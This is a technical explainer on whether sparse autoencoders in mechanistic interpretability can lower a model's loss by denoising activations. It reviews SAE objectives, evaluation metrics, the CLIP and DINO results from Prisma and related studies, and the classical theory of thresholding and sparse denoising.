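# Sparse autoencoders as denoisers: why a sparse reconstruction of activations might lower a model's loss

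## What a sparse autoencoder does and how its effect on a model is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds the internal activations of a larger one from a few parts at a time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, use SAEs to break those activations into pieces that a person can name, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. The rebuilt activation is an approximation, and a model that runs on it usually does its task a little worse. However, *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the approximation lowered the loss in some layers of CLIP, a vision model trained to match images with captions, and of DINO, which learns from images without labels. The paper suggests that the SAE might be removing noise.

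### Activations, the residual stream and the CLS token

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language and vision models, splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and square patches in images. At every layer, the network computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. In GPT-2 small, an early language model that much of this research uses, each activation has 768 entries.

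The residual stream is the vector passed from layer to layer. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back, so after eight layers the stream is the token's starting vector plus what the eight layers added. Most of the SAEs discussed here work on the residual stream, but the method applies equally to the output of one component, such as the MLP, the small feedforward network inside each layer.

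Vision transformers usually have an extra token, called the class token or CLS token, that corresponds to no part of the image. It starts as the same learned vector for every image and gathers information from the patches as it passes through the layers. CLIP takes its final description of the image from this token. The CLS token therefore has different statistics from the patches, and Joseph and colleagues trained some of their SAEs on CLS tokens alone.

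### Taking an activation apart

Sparse autoencoders rebuild activations because single entries of the activation vector tend to respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Under a common hypothesis, called superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. If only a few features are present on any one input, finding a set of directions that can build every activation from just a few members may recover those features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) identifies this with sparse dictionary learning, an older problem in signal processing.

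An SAE is a cheap way of attempting it. Given an activation $x$ with $d$ entries, it computes a code $f$ with $m$ entries, where $m$ is normally much larger than $d$, and then a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the vector $b_{\text{enc}}$ form the encoder, $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ form the decoder, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function that sets most entries of the code $f$ to zero. Each entry of $f$ is called a latent. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. The reconstruction is a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of the few directions whose latents are active. Some versions subtract the decoder bias from $x$ before encoding, but this makes no important difference here. Dictionaries can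 be very wide. Joseph and colleagues used 49,152 latents for CLIP's 768 dimensions, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

With that many latents, the SAE could copy any activation exactly if nothing limited how many could be active at once. For example, if $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, two latents per dimension are enough, one for the positive part of the entry and one for the negative part. The pressure to discard information therefore comes from the sparsity constraint, and there are two main ways to impose it.

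The older one keeps ReLU and adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The L1 norm $\lVert f \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. A latent stays active only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the weighted penalty. Training must also hold the length of the dictionary directions fixed. Otherwise, the SAE could reduce the penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking every latent and lengthening every direction to match. The L1 term also pulls the latents that remain active towards zero, a side effect called shrinkage.

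TopK drops the L1 penalty, so training minimises the squared error alone. The encoder computes all its values, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. This lets the researcher choose the number of active latents directly instead of tuning $\lambda$ to reach it. Gao and colleagues found that TopK gave a smaller error than ReLU with L1 at the same sparsity. A variant called BatchTopK, which *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses throughout, picks the largest values across a batch of tokens, so a complicated token can have more active latents than a simple one. JumpReLU instead zeroes every value below a learned threshold.

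None of these objectives contains the larger model's own loss. The SAE learns to reconstruct the activations it is given, and its training doesn't take into account whether the network predicts the next word or recognises the dog. Bricken and colleagues considered this an advantage, because the effects on the model's output could then serve as an independent check on the latents. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) considered it a fault in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Squared error rewards the SAE for reproducing whatever varies a lot, which need not be what the later layers use.

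Their experiments support this. They trained "end-to-end" SAEs to match the model's outputs rather than its activations. On layer 6 of GPT-2 small, a standard SAE with about 69 active latents raised the model's loss by 0.145, from an original 3.139. An end-to-end SAE raised it by nearly the same amount, 0.144, with only about 28 active latents. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) got much of the benefit with less compute by adding an output-matching term for only the last 25 million tokens of training, which cut the rise in loss by 20 to 50 percent. So part of the rise in loss from a standard SAE comes from its training objective rather than from sparsity itself. This complicates the denoising question, because if a standard SAE does lower the model's loss, it does so without being trained to.

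### Putting the reconstruction back

Researchers usually test an SAE by running the model up to the chosen layer, replacing the activation $x$ with $\hat{x}$, and running the remaining layers with their weights unchanged. The resulting task loss is called the downstream loss. For a language model, it is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a test set.

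Two simpler measures need no substitution. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, give 20 to 200 as the typical range for language models. Explained variance measures how much of the activations' variation survives in the reconstruction:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

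Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data. A perfect copy scores 1, and an SAE that always outputs the mean scores 0. The score depends on the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$ only through its length, so two errors of equal size count the same even if one ruins the model's predictions and the other doesn't change them.

Loss recovered is the measure that takes the model into account. It places the downstream loss on a scale between two reference points, the loss of the intact model and the loss when the researcher replaces the activation with zeros (zero-ablation):

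$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

Suppose an intact model has a loss of 2.0, and zeroing the layer raises it to 7.0. An SAE that brings the loss down to 2.1 has recovered 4.9 of the 5.0 increase, or 98%. If the loss with the SAE is 1.95, the score is 5.05 divided by 5.0, or 101%. A score above 100% means the model predicted better with the reconstruction than with its own activation.

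Scores in the high nineties are common. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2026) reports an average of 0.99 for standard TopK SAEs on two language models, at an explained variance of about 0.84. Perhaps much of the missing variance hardly mattered, but the score makes the SAE's errors look small because the baseline, a zeroed residual stream, gives a very high loss. Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the resulting loss was what they would expect from a language model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

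The size of the baseline gap also distorts comparisons between sites. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reports figures for Gemma-7B, a Google language model whose intact loss was 2.54. Zeroing the residual stream at layer 13 raised the loss above 30, while zeroing the output of that layer's MLP raised it only to 2.59. An SAE that raised the loss by 0.01 would therefore score 99.96% on the residual stream but about 78% on the MLP. A small baseline gap also magnifies decreases in loss, so a score well above 100% may reflect a tiny gap rather than a large improvement. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that the raw change in loss may be more informative, and it clearly is for the question of denoising.

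A good substitution score is also weak evidence that the dictionary has found real features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder was frozen at random values. The frozen versions did only modestly worse on downstream loss, and a version whose decoder could move slightly from its random start matched and sometimes beat fully trained ReLU SAEs.

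### Matching the model and beating it

Loss recovered mixes faithfulness with accuracy. A faithful reconstruction leaves the model's behavior unchanged, while an accurate model predicts the right answer. As long as substitution raises the loss, a smaller increase indicates progress on both, so mixing them does little harm. Once the loss falls below the intact model's, a further drop still indicates better accuracy but not greater faithfulness.

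Faithfulness has its own measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's outputs before and after substitution. If the intact model gives each possible answer $y$ the probability $p(y)$, and the model with the SAE gives it $\hat{p}(y)$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, \hat{p}) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{\hat{p}(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive whenever they differ. It does not use the correct answer. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) defines a KL score alongside the cross-entropy score, also with zero-ablation as the bottom of the scale. *C²R* (2026) uses a version with the two distributions swapped. Neither score can exceed 1, so neither can show an improvement.

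A small example shows how the KL divergence and the change in loss can differ. An intact model gives each of a set of similar photographs a 60% chance of showing a dog and a 40% chance of showing a wolf. Inserting the SAE changes these probabilities to 65% and 35%. The KL divergence is about 0.005 whatever the photographs show, but the loss falls by 0.080 on a dog and rises by 0.134 on a wolf. If 60% of the photographs show dogs, as the intact model estimated, the average loss rises by 0.005, equal to the KL divergence. If 70% show dogs, the average loss falls by 0.016.

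The agreement in the 60% case is no accident. Write $q(y)$ for the true frequency of each answer given the input. The expected change in loss is

$$L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{intact}} = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, \hat{p}) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p)$$

averaged over inputs. If the intact model's probabilities were already the true ones, the last term would vanish and no substitution of any kind could lower the loss. An SAE can lower it only where the model's own predictions are off, and only by moving them closer to the truth. Real models leave plenty of room for that.

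A reconstruction that lowers the model's loss is unfaithful to the model. Somebody who wants to know why a network mistook a dog for a wolf needs a copy that makes the same mistake. Even a close match in outputs does not show that a reconstruction is faithful. Braun and colleagues found that, at a similar downstream loss, their purely end-to-end SAEs reproduced the activations of later layers much worse than standard SAEs did, which suggests that the model was reaching similar answers through different computations.

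The activation can be written as $x = \hat{x} + e$, where $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction and $e$ is the reconstruction error. The intact model computes with both parts, and substituting $\hat{x}$ for $x$ removes $e$. This can lower the loss only if the later layers respond to something in $e$ and that response, on balance, makes the predictions worse on the test data. That would be surprising, because those layers were trained on activations that included $e$. The SAE must also have left out the harmful part without any information about the task, since it was trained only to minimize squared error with a limit on active latents. The denoising explanation proposes that the harmful part is noise, meaning variation in the activation that represents no feature of the input, and that a sparse code has trouble reproducing such noise.

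## Where the loss fell: results in CLIP and DINO

The measurements behind the denoising explanation come from two vision models with quite different training. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained them together on about 400 million captioned images, so that the vector the image encoder produces for a photograph, its embedding, points in roughly the same direction as the embedding of its caption. CLIP can then classify images without further training. A researcher writes one caption per class, such as "A photo of a tabby cat", and picks the class whose caption embedding is closest to the image's. If $u$ is the image's embedding and $v_c$ is the caption embedding for class $c$, both scaled to length 1, the model's probability for that class is

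$$p(c) = \frac{\exp(s\,u^\top v_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(s\,u^\top v_{c'})}$$

Here $s$ is a scaling factor that CLIP learned in training. The classification loss is $-\log p(c)$ for the correct class, averaged over images.

DINO has no text encoder. During training, one copy of a vision transformer learned to match the output of a second copy given a different crop of the same image. The trained model outputs a general description of the image, so measuring its classification loss requires a separate classifier on top.

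### Fry's experiment

Hugo Fry reported a lower loss in 2024, an early result that Joseph and colleagues cite as a precedent. He trained an SAE on the class token's activations late in CLIP ViT-Large, using ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The SAE used ReLU with an L1 penalty and had 64 latents for each of the activation's 1,024 dimensions. On average, 26 latents were active per image, and the reconstruction explained 86% of the variance.

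To measure the effect on the model, Fry gave each image the caption "A photo of a {label}.", filling in the name of its ImageNet class, and computed the contrastive loss that OpenAI had used to train CLIP. This loss measures how well the model matches each image in a batch to its caption and each caption to its image. The loss was 1.895 for the intact model and 1.775 with the SAE in place, a fall of about 6%. Fry wrote that the cause was unclear to him, though he later favoured an explanation based on the difference between ImageNet and CLIP's training data.

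The contrastive loss is poorly suited to ImageNet because two photographs of the same breed of dog get identical captions. If both are in the same batch, the loss penalises the model for failing to tell those captions apart. But this affects both figures, so it doesn't explain the difference by itself.

Fry reports that the loss with the SAE dropped below the intact model's within the first 40,000 training tokens, which is harder to reconcile with a careful removal of noise. With one class token per image, that means 40,000 images, fewer than the 65,536 latents in the dictionary. The SAE can hardly have learned a good set of features by then. Apparently a crude approximation of the activations, perhaps their average plus some common directions, was enough to lower the loss. Such an approximation can also remove noise, so denoising remains possible, but the improvement may not depend on finding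 the features that CLIP uses.

Some images also activate far more latents than the average of 26. Fry trained a smaller SAE with a similar average and found one image that activated 6,458 of its latents, 39% of the dictionary. In both SAEs, most latents belonged to a cluster whose members rarely activated, responded to no recognisable kind of image, and had nearly identical encoder directions.

### Layer by layer

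Joseph and colleagues ran the test in every layer of two smaller models, CLIP ViT-B/32 and the base version of DINO. Both have twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11, and activations with 768 entries. The CLIP model cuts an image into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. They trained the SAEs on one pass through ImageNet, some on all tokens, some on only the class token, and some on only the image patches, which the paper calls spatial tokens. Joseph had advised Fry, who planned to continue his research within the Prisma library, so this work is not entirely independent of his.

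The clearest results come from CLIP's class token, using TopK SAEs with exactly 64 active latents. Up to layer 6, substituting the SAE's reconstruction changes the loss by no more than 0.0001. From layer 7 to layer 11, the loss falls by 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0006, 0.0018 and 0.0044. At layer 11 it goes from 6.7622 to 6.7578. Joseph and colleagues suggest denoising as an explanation because the effect grows as the class token's representation develops, but they say the precise mechanism is unclear.

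The loss probably stays flat in the early layers because the class token begins as the same vector for every image, which leaves little for an early SAE to get wrong. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that in blocks 3 and 5 of another vision transformer, 16 and 31 active latents were enough to rebuild the class token almost perfectly. An SAE with so little error removes almost nothing from the activations, including noise. In a related paper, *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found that the class token changes from a sparse to a much richer representation around layers 6 and 7, which is also where the loss begins to fall.

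The loss fell most at layer 11, which narrows the possible explanations. After that layer, the class token passes through only a normalisation step and a linear projection to become CLIP's image embedding, so no later attention or MLP could respond to noise in a complicated way. The SAE must have improved the direction of the final embedding almost directly.

The table below compares Fry's result with those for Prisma's SAEs and transcoders. A transcoder is like an SAE, but it uses its sparse code to predict a component's output from its input. The SAEs reconstruct the residual stream except in rows that mention the MLP.

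| Model and sparse coder | Layers where the loss fell | Largest fall | Largest rise | L0 where the loss fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-Large, ReLU, class token (Fry) | The one layer tested | 1.895 to 1.775 | None | 26 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, TopK, class token | 7 to 11 | 6.7622 to 6.7578 (layer 11) | 0.0001 | 64 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, ReLU, class token | None | None | 6.7622 to 6.7853 (layer 11) | – |
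| CLIP ViT-B/32, ReLU, all tokens | 7 to 10 | 6.762 to 6.760 (layer 10) | 6.762 to 6.767 (layer 2) | 1,293 to 1,688 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, ReLU, all tokens, MLP output | 7 to 11 | 6.762 to 6.759 (layer 11) | Under 0.001 | 748 to 1,535 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, ReLU, spatial tokens | None | None | 6.7621 to 6.7638 (layer 10) | – |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, TopK transcoders | None of the 11 listed | None | 6.7621 to 6.7767 (layer 1) | – |
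| DINO base, ReLU, all tokens | 4 to 7 and 10 | 1.8854 to 1.8694 (layer 7) | 1.8851 to 2.0061 (layer 2) | 835 to 1,086 |

The ReLU SAEs for the class token seem to contradict the TopK ones. They worked on the same activations, but none of them lowered the loss, and at layer 11 the loss rose by 0.0231. They were also much worse SAEs. At layer 11, the ReLU SAE explained only 65% of the variance with an average of 386 active latents, while the TopK SAE explained 84% with 64. One pass through ImageNet supplies about 1.28 million class tokens, which is roughly 313 training steps at the batch size of 4,096 that Joseph and colleagues give, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 200. If those settings applied to the class-token SAEs, the ReLU versions may have been undertrained. Their failure is therefore only weak evidence against denoising, but it does show that improving CLIP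 depends on which variance the SAE discards.

The results for the spatial SAEs are less informative. At layer 11 these SAEs could not have changed the loss, because CLIP's output comes from the class token, which the patches no longer affect by that point. In most earlier layers they explained 99% of the variance and left the loss unchanged to four decimal places. The exception was layer 10, where an SAE with only 89 active latents raised the loss by 0.0017.

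The transcoders raised the loss in every layer listed, by between 0.0009 and 0.0146. Their task is harder than reconstruction because a transcoder has to approximate the MLP's computation as well as represent the result sparsely. Errors in that approximation could hide a gain from denoising.

In DINO, the SAEs lowered the loss at five of the twelve layers and raised it at the other seven, mostly by larger amounts. The biggest fall was 0.0159, at layer 7. At layer 8, the loss rose by 0.0931, to 1.9786. The residual stream usually changes only gradually between neighbouring layers, so DINO's activations are unlikely to be full of harmful noise at layer 7 and free of it at layer 8. The SAEs differ more, since the one at layer 7 had an average of 1,086 active latents and explained 98% of the variance, while the one at layer 8 had 530 and explained 90%.

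### The size of the falls

CLIP's loss values in Prisma are surprisingly high. A model that gave each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes the same probability would have a loss of $\ln 1000$, or 6.908, which is almost exactly CLIP's loss after zeroing the residual stream. The intact model's loss is 6.7622, only 0.146 lower. CLIP classifies most ImageNet images correctly, but this loss corresponds to a typical probability of only 0.1157% for the correct class, compared with 0.1% for blind guessing. With the SAE at layer 11, that probability rises to 0.1162%. The evaluation may have left out the scaling factor $s$. Omitting it would make the probabilities nearly equal.

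The related steering paper contains losses for the same CLIP model on another scale, with the intact loss near 3.41. All 24 SAEs in its table, which covers the MLP outputs of layers 0 to 5, raised the loss, by between 0.003 and 1.107. Several seem to be the same SAEs as in Prisma, since they have the same L1 coefficient and nearly identical sparsity and explained variance. One of these, at layer 1, raised the loss by 0.062 on this scale but by less than 0.001 on Prisma's.

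Prisma's CLIP losses are insensitive, so a fall of 0.0044 may matter more than its size suggests. The fall might also shrink or disappear on the other scale. The steering paper's table doesn't settle this, because it stops at layer 5 and the falls begin at layer 7.

That paper also lists TopK SAEs for "all patches", with 64 active latents, in layers 1 to 11. They explained only 68 to 83% of the variance, yet the loss stayed at 6.762 in every layer. The layer 11 SAE missed 22% of the variance and would almost certainly have changed CLIP's output if it had replaced the class token, so perhaps the substitution affected only the spatial tokens. Whatever the reason, these results are poor evidence for or against a fall in loss.

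The highest score in Prisma's tables, 135.77% of the loss recovered, comes from a tiny baseline gap. It belongs to the MLP output at layer 11, where the SAE lowered the loss from 6.762 to 6.759, a fall of about 0.003. Zeroing that MLP output raises the loss only to 6.768, so the denominator is about 0.006:

$$\frac{6.768 - 6.759}{6.768 - 6.762} = \frac{0.009}{0.006} = 150\%$$

The published 135.77% presumably comes from unrounded losses. In the residual stream at the same layer, the denominator is 0.146, so a fall of 0.003 would score about 102%. The TopK class-token SAE at layer 11 scored 102.97% with a fall of 0.0044, which is a larger improvement than the one scored at 135.77%.

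Joseph and colleagues report no error bars or repeated training runs with different random seeds, and they don't state which ImageNet images they used for the evaluation. The tables allow a rough estimate of the noise, because the intact DINO model should have the same loss in every row, but the values range from 1.8850 to 1.8855. The fall of 0.0009 at layer 10 is not much bigger than that variation, while the fall at layer 7 is about thirty times as large. For CLIP's class token, the intact loss varies by only 0.0001, which makes the falls at layers 7 and 8 doubtful and those at layers 9 to 11 more credible. The falls also grow steadily over five separately trained SAEs, which is hard to attribute to chance. These comparisons don't show how much the result would change if someone trained the same SAE again.

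The researchers tried a range of learning rates and L1 coefficients, but their stated aim was a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, so there is less reason to worry that they selected SAEs for a low loss.

### More active latents than dimensions

Most of the SAEs that lowered the loss in Prisma had little of the bottleneck that the denoising argument relies on. Fourteen ReLU SAEs lowered it, nine for CLIP and five for DINO. Thirteen of them averaged more active latents than the activation's 768 dimensions, and the other averaged 748.

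In the exact copy with two latents per dimension, only one latent in each pair is active at a time, so 768 active latents can be enough to reproduce everything, including noise. A trained dictionary is laid out differently, but a code with 1,500 active latents still has many ways to represent noise. It is sparse only relative to the dictionary's 49,152 latents. The remaining error probably comes more from shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty and from an imperfect encoder than from a lack of available latents.

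Within DINO, the sparser SAEs did worse. The three with the fewest active latents, between 507 and 549, all raised the loss by more than 0.05, and the five that lowered it each had at least 835. If a tight bottleneck removed harmful noise, one might expect the sparser SAEs to help at least somewhat. The comparison is only suggestive, because each SAE belongs to a different layer and a code that is too sparse also loses useful features.

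Vision SAEs don't have to be this dense. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) reports SAEs with about 30 active latents for several vision models. They explained 90% of the variance in a CLIP model with smaller patches and 96% in the base version of DINOv2, DINO's successor. Joseph and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the high number of active latents in Prisma, including denser information in images and training methods developed for language models. The sparser SAEs in *Beyond Semantics* make the second reason more plausible. However, the comparison covers only reconstruction, so it doesn't show whether sparse codes for all tokens would lower the loss.

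Explained variance is an unreliable guide in vision models because a few tokens can have very large activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a vision model where one direction accounts for 96% of the variance. An SAE with 32 active latents left unexplained only 1.3% of the total variance but 34% of what the paper calls the content. The 98 or 99% explained variance that Joseph and colleagues report for many of their all-token SAEs could hide a similar omission. If so, those SAEs discard more than they seem to, and their errors could matter more to the model.

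The TopK SAEs for the class token avoid most of these problems. With 64 active latents for 768 dimensions, each reconstruction lies in a small part of the activation space. The very large activations in CLIP belong to spatial tokens, which these SAEs don't process. At layer 11 the SAE discarded 16% of the variance, but the loss still fell. Fry's SAE had a similar explained variance and fewer active latents on average. These two results on CLIP's class token are the best evidence for denoising in vision models, and the all-token results for CLIP and DINO add little.

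### Later tests

No direct replication of either result is known. The closest later test is in *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025), which also replaced CLIP's final-layer class token with its reconstruction from a TopK SAE. The paper tested ViT-B/32, the same model as in Prisma, and ViT-B/16, which has smaller patches. It measured zero-shot accuracy instead of loss, on CIFAR-100 (small images of everyday objects and animals), CUB-200 (birds) and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet).

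Accuracy fell in all six cases. For ViT-B/32, it dropped from 61.07% to 58.22% on CIFAR-100, from 51.76% to 48.08% on CUB-200, and from 56.64% to 36.33% on Tiny-ImageNet. For ViT-B/16, the drops ranged from 0.54 to 6.24 percentage points. Replacing the class token in every layer at once raised accuracy in one of six cases, by 0.09 points. Chatzoudis and colleagues attribute the harm to reconstruction error entering CLIP's embedding.

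This counts against any general claim that SAEs denoise CLIP, but it doesn't refute the earlier measurements. A model's loss can fall while its accuracy stays the same or drops, for example if it becomes less confident in its wrong answers. Joseph and colleagues report losses without accuracy figures, so the results can't be compared directly. Chatzoudis and colleagues also trained their SAEs on less data, at most 100,000 images from each dataset's own training set, which may have made the reconstructions worse. Still, the dataset where accuracy fell most was a version of ImageNet.

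One modified reconstruction did beat intact CLIP on one dataset. Multiplying the active latents by 1.5 before decoding raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by 1.62 points for ViT-B/32 and 2.85 for ViT-B/16. The same change left accuracy below the intact model's on CUB-200 and Tiny-ImageNet. The ordinary reconstruction discarded the same error but lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy, so the gain must have come at least partly from the stronger latents.

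A model that combines vision and language gave similar results. *Line of Sight* (2025) reports that accuracy on questions about images fell slightly when SAE reconstructions replaced the activations of all image tokens. When reconstructions replaced the activations of the text tokens as well, accuracy fell almost to chance, which the paper attributes to a mismatch between the SAEs' training data and the test questions.

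Some researchers report better classification from CLIP reconstructions, but their methods use class labels. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) identifies the latents most often active for each class in labelled training images and keeps only those latents in the reconstruction. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) follows the same procedure. Choosing latents by class adds information about the task that an ordinary SAE never receives, so a gain from this method could come from the labels even if the activations contained no noise.

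## How a sparse approximation separates signal from noise

Statisticians used sparse approximation to clean up recordings and images decades before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. Their argument starts from an assumption about the data:

$$x = Ds + n$$

Here $x$ is the activation, the columns of $D$ are the directions of $m$ possible features, and the code $s$ has only $k$ non-zero entries. The signal $Ds$ stays within the few dimensions that its $k$ directions span, while the noise $n$ spreads evenly over all $d$ dimensions, so the two can be separated. The noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension, so its energy (its expected squared length) is $d\sigma^2$.

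### When the active features are known

Suppose somebody reveals which $k$ features are active on a given input. The best way to remove noise is then to project the activation onto the subspace those features span, which means keeping the part of $x$ that they can build and dropping the rest. If $P$ is the projection, then

$$Px = Ds + Pn, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Pn \rVert^2 = k\sigma^2$$

The signal is unchanged because it already lies in the subspace, while the noise keeps only the fraction of its energy that lies there, which is $k/d$. Fletcher, Rangan and colleagues (2006) start from this in *Denoising by Sparse Approximation*. For the SAEs that Joseph and colleagues trained on CLIP's class token, $k$ is 64 and $d$ is 768, so a perfect choice of latents would remove all but 8.3% of the noise energy, and the reconstruction error would consist only of noise.

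A perfect SAE would therefore have an explained variance below 100%. The class-token SAE at layer 11 missed 16% of the variance. If all of that was noise, then noise made up about 17.5% of the variance in the activations, and the SAE removed nearly all of it. But an SAE that missed 16% by leaving out real features would have the same explained variance.

The $k/d$ argument also depends on the noise being spread evenly. If the noise were concentrated in a few directions, an SAE trained on squared error would reduce its error by giving those directions their own latents, and it would then reproduce the noise along with the signal. The argument also requires $k$ to be well below $d$, so it doesn't apply to most of the all-token SAEs that lowered the loss in CLIP and DINO.

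### Thresholding

In practice, we don't know which features are active. The easiest case is an orthonormal dictionary, where the directions all have length 1 and are perpendicular. There are then only as many directions as dimensions, and each coordinate can be handled separately. The observed value $y$ of a coordinate is its true value plus noise. If the signal is sparse, most true values are zero, so a small $y$ is probably only noise, while a large one probably includes some signal.

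David Donoho and Iain Johnstone developed this idea in the early 1990s for wavelets, which are short, localised waves that can build many natural signals from a few pieces. They studied two rules. Hard thresholding sets every value below a threshold $t$ to zero and leaves the others alone. Soft thresholding also moves the survivors towards zero by $t$:

$$\text{hard}(y) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } |y| > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad \text{soft}(y) = \operatorname{sign}(y)\,\max(|y| - t,\, 0)$$

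Each rule minimises the squared error between $y$ and its estimate $a$ plus a penalty, as Johnstone (1998) explains in *Oracle Inequalities and Nonparametric Function Estimation*. If the penalty is a fixed $t^2$ whenever $a$ is not zero, keeping the coordinate unchanged gives a total of $t^2$ and dropping it gives $y^2$, so the coordinate should be kept if $|y|$ exceeds $t$. If the penalty is instead $2t|a|$, it grows with the size of the estimate, and the minimum comes from shrinking every surviving value toward zero by $t$.

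The two main types of SAE correspond to soft and hard thresholding. ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty do soft thresholding. With an orthonormal dictionary, a penalty weight of $\lambda$ would reduce every active latent by $\lambda/2$, which is the shrinkage seen in ReLU SAEs. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs do hard thresholding because they leave the surviving values unchanged, though TopK's threshold varies with the input. All three usually set negative values to zero, whatever their size, because an SAE's latents can't be negative.

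Suppose a signal has 100 orthonormal coordinates, five with a true value of 10 and the rest zero. Each coordinate has noise of variance 1, so the expected total noise energy is 100. Donoho and Johnstone's standard threshold is $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln m}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $m$ is the number of coordinates. Here it is $\sqrt{2\ln 100} \approx 3.03$. They chose it because the largest of $m$ pure noise values rarely exceeds it when $m$ is large.

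| What happens to the 100 coordinates | Expected error energy |
|---|---|
| Leave them unchanged | 100 |
| Set them all to zero | 500 |
| Keep the five active ones, known in advance | 5 |
| Hard thresholding at 3.03 | 7.5 |
| Soft thresholding at 3.03 | 51 |
| Keep the 5 largest | 5 |
| Keep the 10 largest | about 32 |
| Keep the 3 largest | about 203 |

Hard thresholding gets close to the ideal. It keeps all five active coordinates, each with one unit of noise, and the occasional noise values that pass the threshold add an average of 2.5 to the squared error. Soft thresholding suppresses those noise values almost completely, but it shrinks each of the five active coordinates by 3.03. This shrinkage adds $5 \times 3.03^2$, or about 46, to the squared error, which is most of the total.

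Shrinkage is one possible reason why the ReLU SAEs for CLIP's class token raised the loss while the TopK ones lowered it. Shrinking a feature damages the signal, and this damage can outweigh the benefit of removing noise. CLIP normalises the class token after layer 11, which would undo a uniform reduction in length, but soft thresholding subtracts the same amount from strong and weak features, so weak features lose a larger share.

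The last three rows show TopK with different values of k. With k = 5, the true number of active features, TopK does even better than hard thresholding. With k = 10, it also keeps the five largest noise values, but the result still has only a third of the original noise energy. With k = 3, it drops two real features with energy 100 each, and the error is twice that of the unprocessed data.

Soft thresholding has advantages that this example hides. Donoho (1995), in *De-Noising by Soft-Thresholding*, proved that the cleaned-up function is, with high probability, at least as smooth as the true one, so the method doesn't add spurious wiggles. He also proved that its squared error comes nearly as close to the truth as any method's can, over a wide range of functions. A version of the guarantee in Johnstone's survey applies to any set of true values $s_i$:

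$$\text{expected error} \;\le\; (2\ln m + 1)\Big(\sigma^2 + \sum_i \min(s_i^2,\, \sigma^2)\Big)$$

In the example, the right-hand side is about $10.2 \times 6$, or 61, and the actual error is 51. The sum on the right is the error of somebody who knows in advance which coordinates are worth keeping and drops every coordinate whose true value is smaller than the noise, because keeping it would add more noise than signal. So even ideal denoising discards real features that are weak enough. Johnstone also gives a lower bound showing that no method can avoid the factor of $2\ln m$ in general, because a rare true value of about the threshold's size is hard to tell from the largest noise values.

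Aapo Hyvärinen's "sparse code shrinkage", from 1999, derives similar rules from probability theory. It assumes a prior distribution for the true values with a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, then derives the most probable true value given the noisy one. For a Laplace distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, this estimate is soft thresholding with $t = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma^2/\tau$. The shrinkage increases with the noise and decreases with the typical size of the signal. For sparser distributions, the rule barely changes large values, so it falls between soft and hard thresholding. Hyvärinen learned his directions from clean data, whereas an SAE has to learn them from the noisy activations it is supposed to clean.

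### The price of a large dictionary

An SAE's dictionary is far from orthonormal. With 49,152 directions in 768 dimensions, it can approximate any activation, even one made of noise, in a huge number of ways.

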